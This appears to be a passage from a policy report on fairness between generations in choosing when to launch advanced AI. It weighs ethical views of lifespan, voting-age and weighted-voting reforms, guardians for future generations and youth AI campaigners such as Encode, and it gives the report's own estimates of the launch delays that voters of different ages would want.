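Bostrom notes that the fair innings and full-cup views would differ if living to 500 became normal. A fair innings would presumably become 500 years, while a full cup would still be about seventy. Only the full cup could therefore keep its meaning after a successful launch, but its defenders have to explain why seventy years should be enough when everyone else is getting centuries.

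What the fair innings argument implies depends on which lifespan is the standard when the decision is made. By today's standard, the grandmother has had more than her fair share of life and the grandson less than a third of his. If people lived for 1,400 years, she would have had 6 per cent of a normal life and he would have had 1 per cent, so both would be dying very young. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody is entitled to a lifespan that medicine cannot yet provide. But then the grandmother would gain a claim to centuries of life only once a launch had succeeded, too late for that claim to count in favour of launching.

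Prioritarianism avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a normal lifespan, but very long lives would weaken its preference for the young too. Under the moderate rule based on actual lives, the grandson's death today is about twelve times as bad as his grandmother's if both would otherwise live an ordinary lifespan. If each would otherwise live another 1,400 years, his death would be only about one and a half times as bad.

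## Proposals to protect the young, and how they have worked

Children cannot vote, so they depend on adults to protect their interests. Reformers have proposed giving the young more votes, appointing officials to speak for them and reserving seats for them. Few of these reforms were designed with AI in mind, but some have been in place long enough to assess.

### Do the young need special protection?

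A ten-year-old American has about 70 years left at current death rates. A 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would take away 14 of those years on average, compared with two for an 80-year-old. Unlike adults, a ten-year-old can't vote against a government that runs such a risk. Waiting too long is also easier to correct than launching too soon, because a government that has waited can still launch next year, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone.

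The young may already be losing out in politics. Hinrichs, a social policy researcher, notes that child poverty is higher than poverty among old people in almost all Western countries, and blames this largely on the growing number of older voters. The studies of school budgets, however, suggest that older voters are less selfish than his explanation implies.

Old and sick people can reply that dying during a delay in AI development is irreversible too, and some of the people who can't wait are children. A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills people in their twenties or thirties, has interests closer to an old person's than to his classmates' when it comes to the pace of AI.

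Young people also disagree about what they need protecting from. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, more than a quarter of voters under 35 wanted the government to focus on speed, so an official who demanded a pause on their behalf would be overruling many of them.

Another argument against special protection is that the young will eventually hold power. Today's 20-year-olds will reach the median age of American midterm voters in about 35 years, and can then rewrite pension laws they dislike. This is a good reply to most complaints about unfairness between generations, but it applies to AI only if the decision to launch is still open by then, or if the launch has gone well.

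The case for protection is therefore strongest for children, who can't vote and may not get the vote in time to influence decisions about AI. This justifies giving them a say in those decisions, but it doesn't determine how long AI should be delayed.

### Votes at 16

In 2007, Austria lowered its voting age to 16 for all elections. Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer checked official voting records from Vienna's 2010 election and found that about 64 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds had voted, compared with 56 per cent of people aged 18 to 20. A likely reason is that most 16-year-olds still live with their parents and go to school, while many 18-year-olds have just moved away.

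Scotland let 16-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum. In a survey for the Electoral Commission, 75 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted, compared with 54 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. People overstate their voting in surveys, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large. Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner later found that Scots who could vote at 16 were still more likely to vote in their early twenties than those who had to wait until 18.

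There is much less evidence of an effect on policy. The best evidence comes from the United States, where some states let people register to vote before they turn 18. Graziella Bertocchi and colleagues found that this raised turnout among the young and that these states then spent more on higher education. But young voters do not reliably favour cautious or long-term policies. In Austria, the far-right Freedom Party has often done well among them.

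The UK may be next to lower its voting age. The Representation of the People Bill would lower it to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14. Under-18s can already vote in devolved elections in Scotland and Wales. *Votes at 16* (2026), from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, argues for the change partly on the grounds that decisions made now will affect young people for their entire lives.

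MPs held their final vote on the bill on 2 September 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). It has met more resistance in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* lists amendments including ones to keep the voting age at 18, set it at 17, and hold a referendum on the change within two years. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (2026) reports that opponents accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise". The Lords were still examining the bill in committee on 24 November, according to the British Overseas Voters Forum's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords*.

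### Votes for parents and limits on older voters

In 1970 Douglas Stewart, a visiting professor in California who was tired of conservative pensioners, proposed that everyone should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (Van Parijs, 1998) starts from this proposal and looks more widely for voting rules that would make self-interested voters treat later generations fairly.

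One alternative is to give parents an extra vote for each child. This is now often called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who proposed it in 1986, but the idea is at least a century older. In 1923 the French National Assembly agreed by 440 votes to 135 to consider it together with votes for women, but the government stalled and then lost office. Van Parijs found it used only in Tunisia and Morocco under French rule, where fathers of four or more children briefly had a second vote. Nobody therefore knows how it would work in a modern democracy.

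Another proposal gives people more votes the longer they can expect to live. If everyone had one vote, plus another for each full 25 years they could expect to live, an American in the 1990s would have had three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55. The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek proposed that people vote for the legislature only once, in the year they turned 40, choosing members of the same age for 15-year terms.

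The table applies these rules to the United States, using the timing models' example of a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. The figures are this report's own estimates and assume that everyone entitled to vote does so out of self-interest.

| Voting rule | Age of the median vote | Delay the median voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | 48 | 10 years |
| Votes at 16 | 47 | Just over 10 years |
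| Parents cast a vote for each child | 44 | 11–12 years |
| No vote from age 70 | 43 | 12 years |
| Voting only at 40 | 40 | 13–14 years |
| Extra votes for life expectancy | 39 | 14 years |

Votes at 16 would hardly change the result, because 16- and 17-year-olds would be only about 3 per cent of the electorate. Giving parents extra votes for their children would change it more, but how much depends on whose interests the parents vote for. The table shows the result if they vote in their own interests. If they voted only in their children's interests, the median voter would want about 14 years, the same as if the children had voted. Stein Ringen, a Norwegian sociologist, wanted mothers to cast all the extra votes, because research on family budgets had persuaded him that mothers put children's interests first more often than fathers do.

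Lengthening the delay from 10 to 14 years would cut an 80-year-old's chance of living to the launch from 44 per cent to about 20 per cent. Van Parijs thinks the most serious objection to changing the rules is that a new majority could overshoot in this way, going beyond what fairness requires, and be hard to remove.

Weighting votes by life expectancy would also give less say to groups that die younger. When Van Parijs wrote, black American men had fewer than 50 years left on average by the age of 16, so they would never have had three votes. He calls this unacceptable and suggests using the same age limits for everybody. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, argues that limiting older people's votes is not discrimination, because everyone gets old. Like Daniels's similar argument about health care, this fails for a launch that happens only once.

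The German sociologist Claus Offe raises a different objection. If most voters already want policies that protect the young, the voting rules don't need to change, and if most don't, they won't agree to change them. Van Parijs answers that today's majority may want to bind a later, older electorate, and that people may support the reform for unrelated reasons. For example, some women might support parents' votes because mothers would gain influence.

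These reforms also assume that older voters want something different, which the polls on AI do not support. If people voted on AI as they answer pollsters, moving votes from the old to the young would probably change little, and might weaken support for safety reviews. Something similar happened in a 1990 Swiss referendum on abandoning nuclear power. Support fell from 64 per cent among voters under 30 to 32 per cent among those in their fifties, but rose to 46 per cent among the over-60s. The oldest voters may have judged the long-term danger more impartially because they had less to lose from changing how the country lived.

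Van Parijs concludes that taking the vote from old people is a bad idea. He prefers giving it to younger people and making governments listen to official guardians of future generations.

### Guardians with and without power

Van Parijs thinks a guardian could be useful even though it casts no votes, because people who share the same ideal of fairness often hold convenient beliefs about the facts, such as whether a pension system is affordable. An independent office with access to experts can make those beliefs embarrassing to repeat in public.

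The best-known example is Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to monitor those bodies. The commissioner cannot block a decision, but can review a body's conduct and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, campaigned against a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 and later dropped most of its other major road schemes. Howe's campaign may have helped, but it is impossible to say how much, because the first minister also cited the cost and the damage to wetlands.

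Israel gave its guardian, the Commissioner for Future Generations, more power. From 2001 the commissioner, former judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which could delay the bill. Members of parliament came to resent this power. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and abolished the post in 2010. Shoham and a colleague, Nira Lamay, drew lessons from the experience in a chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*.

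Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, intervene in court cases and call for a halt to activities that harmed the environment. In 2012, a new law ended the office's independence and made the ombudsman a deputy in the general human rights office, with much weaker powers.

In these three countries, the guardians who could obstruct a government lost their positions, and the one who could only advise survived. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, but they give reason to doubt that a guardian could delay an AI launch that a government badly wanted. A guardian could more realistically make ministers publish and defend their estimate of the catastrophe risk.

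A guardian of future generations would also be an odd representative for the grandson, because people not yet born could still benefit after a delay so long that he too would die before it ended. An office for children and young people would represent him better.

### Quotas, citizens' panels and the European strategy

Some countries reserve places for young politicians. In Tunisia's 2018 local elections, parties had to put young candidates near the top of their lists, and about 37 per cent of the winners were 35 or under. The president dissolved the councils in 2023, which left little time to see whether the young members governed differently.

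Van Parijs expects little from quotas, because politicians of any age have to please the same ageing electorate, but evidence from Japan suggests he is too pessimistic. Charles McClean compared towns where a younger candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost, and found that the younger mayors spent more on child welfare.

Citizens' panels avoid elections by choosing members at random. Winzer's *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) describes how officials brought together 150 people from all the member states for the European Union's first strategy on fairness between generations, published in March 2026. According to the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, the panel wanted limits on how people use AI, ethical standards and responsible access.

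Planners can also keep the same panel but ask its members to take the view of future residents. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents at its planning workshops to imagine they were living in 2060. Those groups prioritized harder, longer-term projects than groups who planned as themselves. The same exercise might help adults of any age think about AI on behalf of today's children.

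The European strategy treats AI mainly as a matter of skills, jobs and access, and does not discuss catastrophe or how fast AI should develop. The Commission will ask its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI and fairness, and is working with the UN on an AI tool for exploring a policy's long-term effects. It also promises an index of fairness between generations, continued use of a "Youth Check" on how major proposals would affect young people, and a progress report in early 2028.

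Critics find the strategy weak. *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action*, from The Good Lobby, objects that it mostly relies on existing tools, and the European Youth Forum wants the Youth Check to become compulsory. The strategy is a policy paper, not a law, so nobody could use it to stop or speed up an AI project. It is partly meant to carry out the UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted in 2024 and which isn't binding either.

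### What young campaigners have won

In 2020, at the age of 15, Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an American group that campaigns for AI laws. In 2024 she and four colleagues, all aged 22 or under, published *AI 2030*, an agenda for governments and companies. The South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. The activists justified their demands partly by their age, writing that "we have the greatest stake in what happens next".

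Encode lists several victories since then:

- A California law, SB 53, requires the companies with the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers.
- New York's RAISE Act requires such companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- An Illinois law requires outside auditors to check their safety practices.
- A federal law makes it official policy that only a positive decision by the president can launch a nuclear weapon.

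The group also organised the coalition that fought attempts in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws, including a proposed ten-year ban.

Encode was one of many groups behind these laws. A California State Assembly analysis lists it as one of three sponsors of SB 53, which business groups opposed. The bill might have passed without Encode, but companies evidently take the group seriously. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) describes Encode's complaint that OpenAI used legal demands for documents to intimidate it. OpenAI linked the demands to Encode's support for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company.

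None of the laws on Encode's list imposes a pause. Outside audits may delay a release by weeks or months, which would do little harm to an 80-year-old. Such audits are also close to what older Americans say they want. Although young campaigners have been winning these rules, voters over 65 in the AI Policy Institute's poll were much more supportive of safety reviews than voters under 35.

Encode has moved away from speaking only for the young. It used to call itself youth-led and now calls itself a small advocacy team. Qureshi describes a coalition that now includes conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. The shift is probably good politics, since a law to prevent catastrophe protects people of every age.

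Younger activists have made different demands. *UNICEF Youth Voice Prasiddhi Singh Demands Safe, Inclusive AI for Children* lists eight that a 13-year-old put to Indian officials in 2026, including data protection, investment in education and safeguards against harmful content. Like the European strategy, these demands concern how children live with AI now.

### Measures that help both young and old

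Reforms that shift power between age groups settle the conflict in one side's favour. Faster safety research, specialised medical AI and wider access to drug trials could reduce it. Faster safety research would do the most to narrow the gap between how long older and younger people want to delay AI, but nobody knows how to guarantee it. Regulators and drug companies could open trials to more old people without a scientific breakthrough.

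Faster safety work would also make both age groups safer. If safety work halved the risk each year instead of cutting it by a tenth, and each person could choose the launch date, an 80-year-old's chance of reaching a safe launch would rise from 80 to 86 per cent, and a 20-year-old's from about 95 to 99 per cent (this reference's own calculation). But research is a small part of what campaigners have won. The one research item on Encode's list is a passage in a Senate committee report that directs DARPA, the US military's research agency, to give priority to making AI reliable and understandable before using it in defence. The passage can influence how DARPA spends its existing budget but does not add to it.

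Specialised medical AI could give older people modest gains without a launch. It would change the launch date that suits an 80-year-old only if it nearly halved her yearly chance of death. Even a drug that prevented one death in five would fall far short of that. The main danger is that tools for designing medicines could also help someone design a pathogen, so developers would have to control who uses the most capable tools.

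Drug trials have often left out the people who most need the results. A US Food and Drug Administration review of cancer drug trials from the late 1990s and early 2000s found that people aged 75 and over were 9 per cent of participants but 31 per cent of American cancer patients. Companies exclude older people because their other illnesses and medicines make side effects harder to interpret. As a result, doctors lack good evidence about how a drug works at 80, and old patients lose their only chance of getting a drug years before approval, though some volunteers will always receive a placebo.

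Older volunteers would also make trials of life-extending treatments smaller. A four-year trial designed to detect a one-fifth fall in the death rate would need about 5,400 people aged 75, or about 3,400 aged 80, because a larger share of the 80-year-olds would die during the trial (again this reference's own calculation). If recruitment went at the same pace, the grandmother would learn sooner whether the treatment worked, and her grandson would know decades before he needed it.
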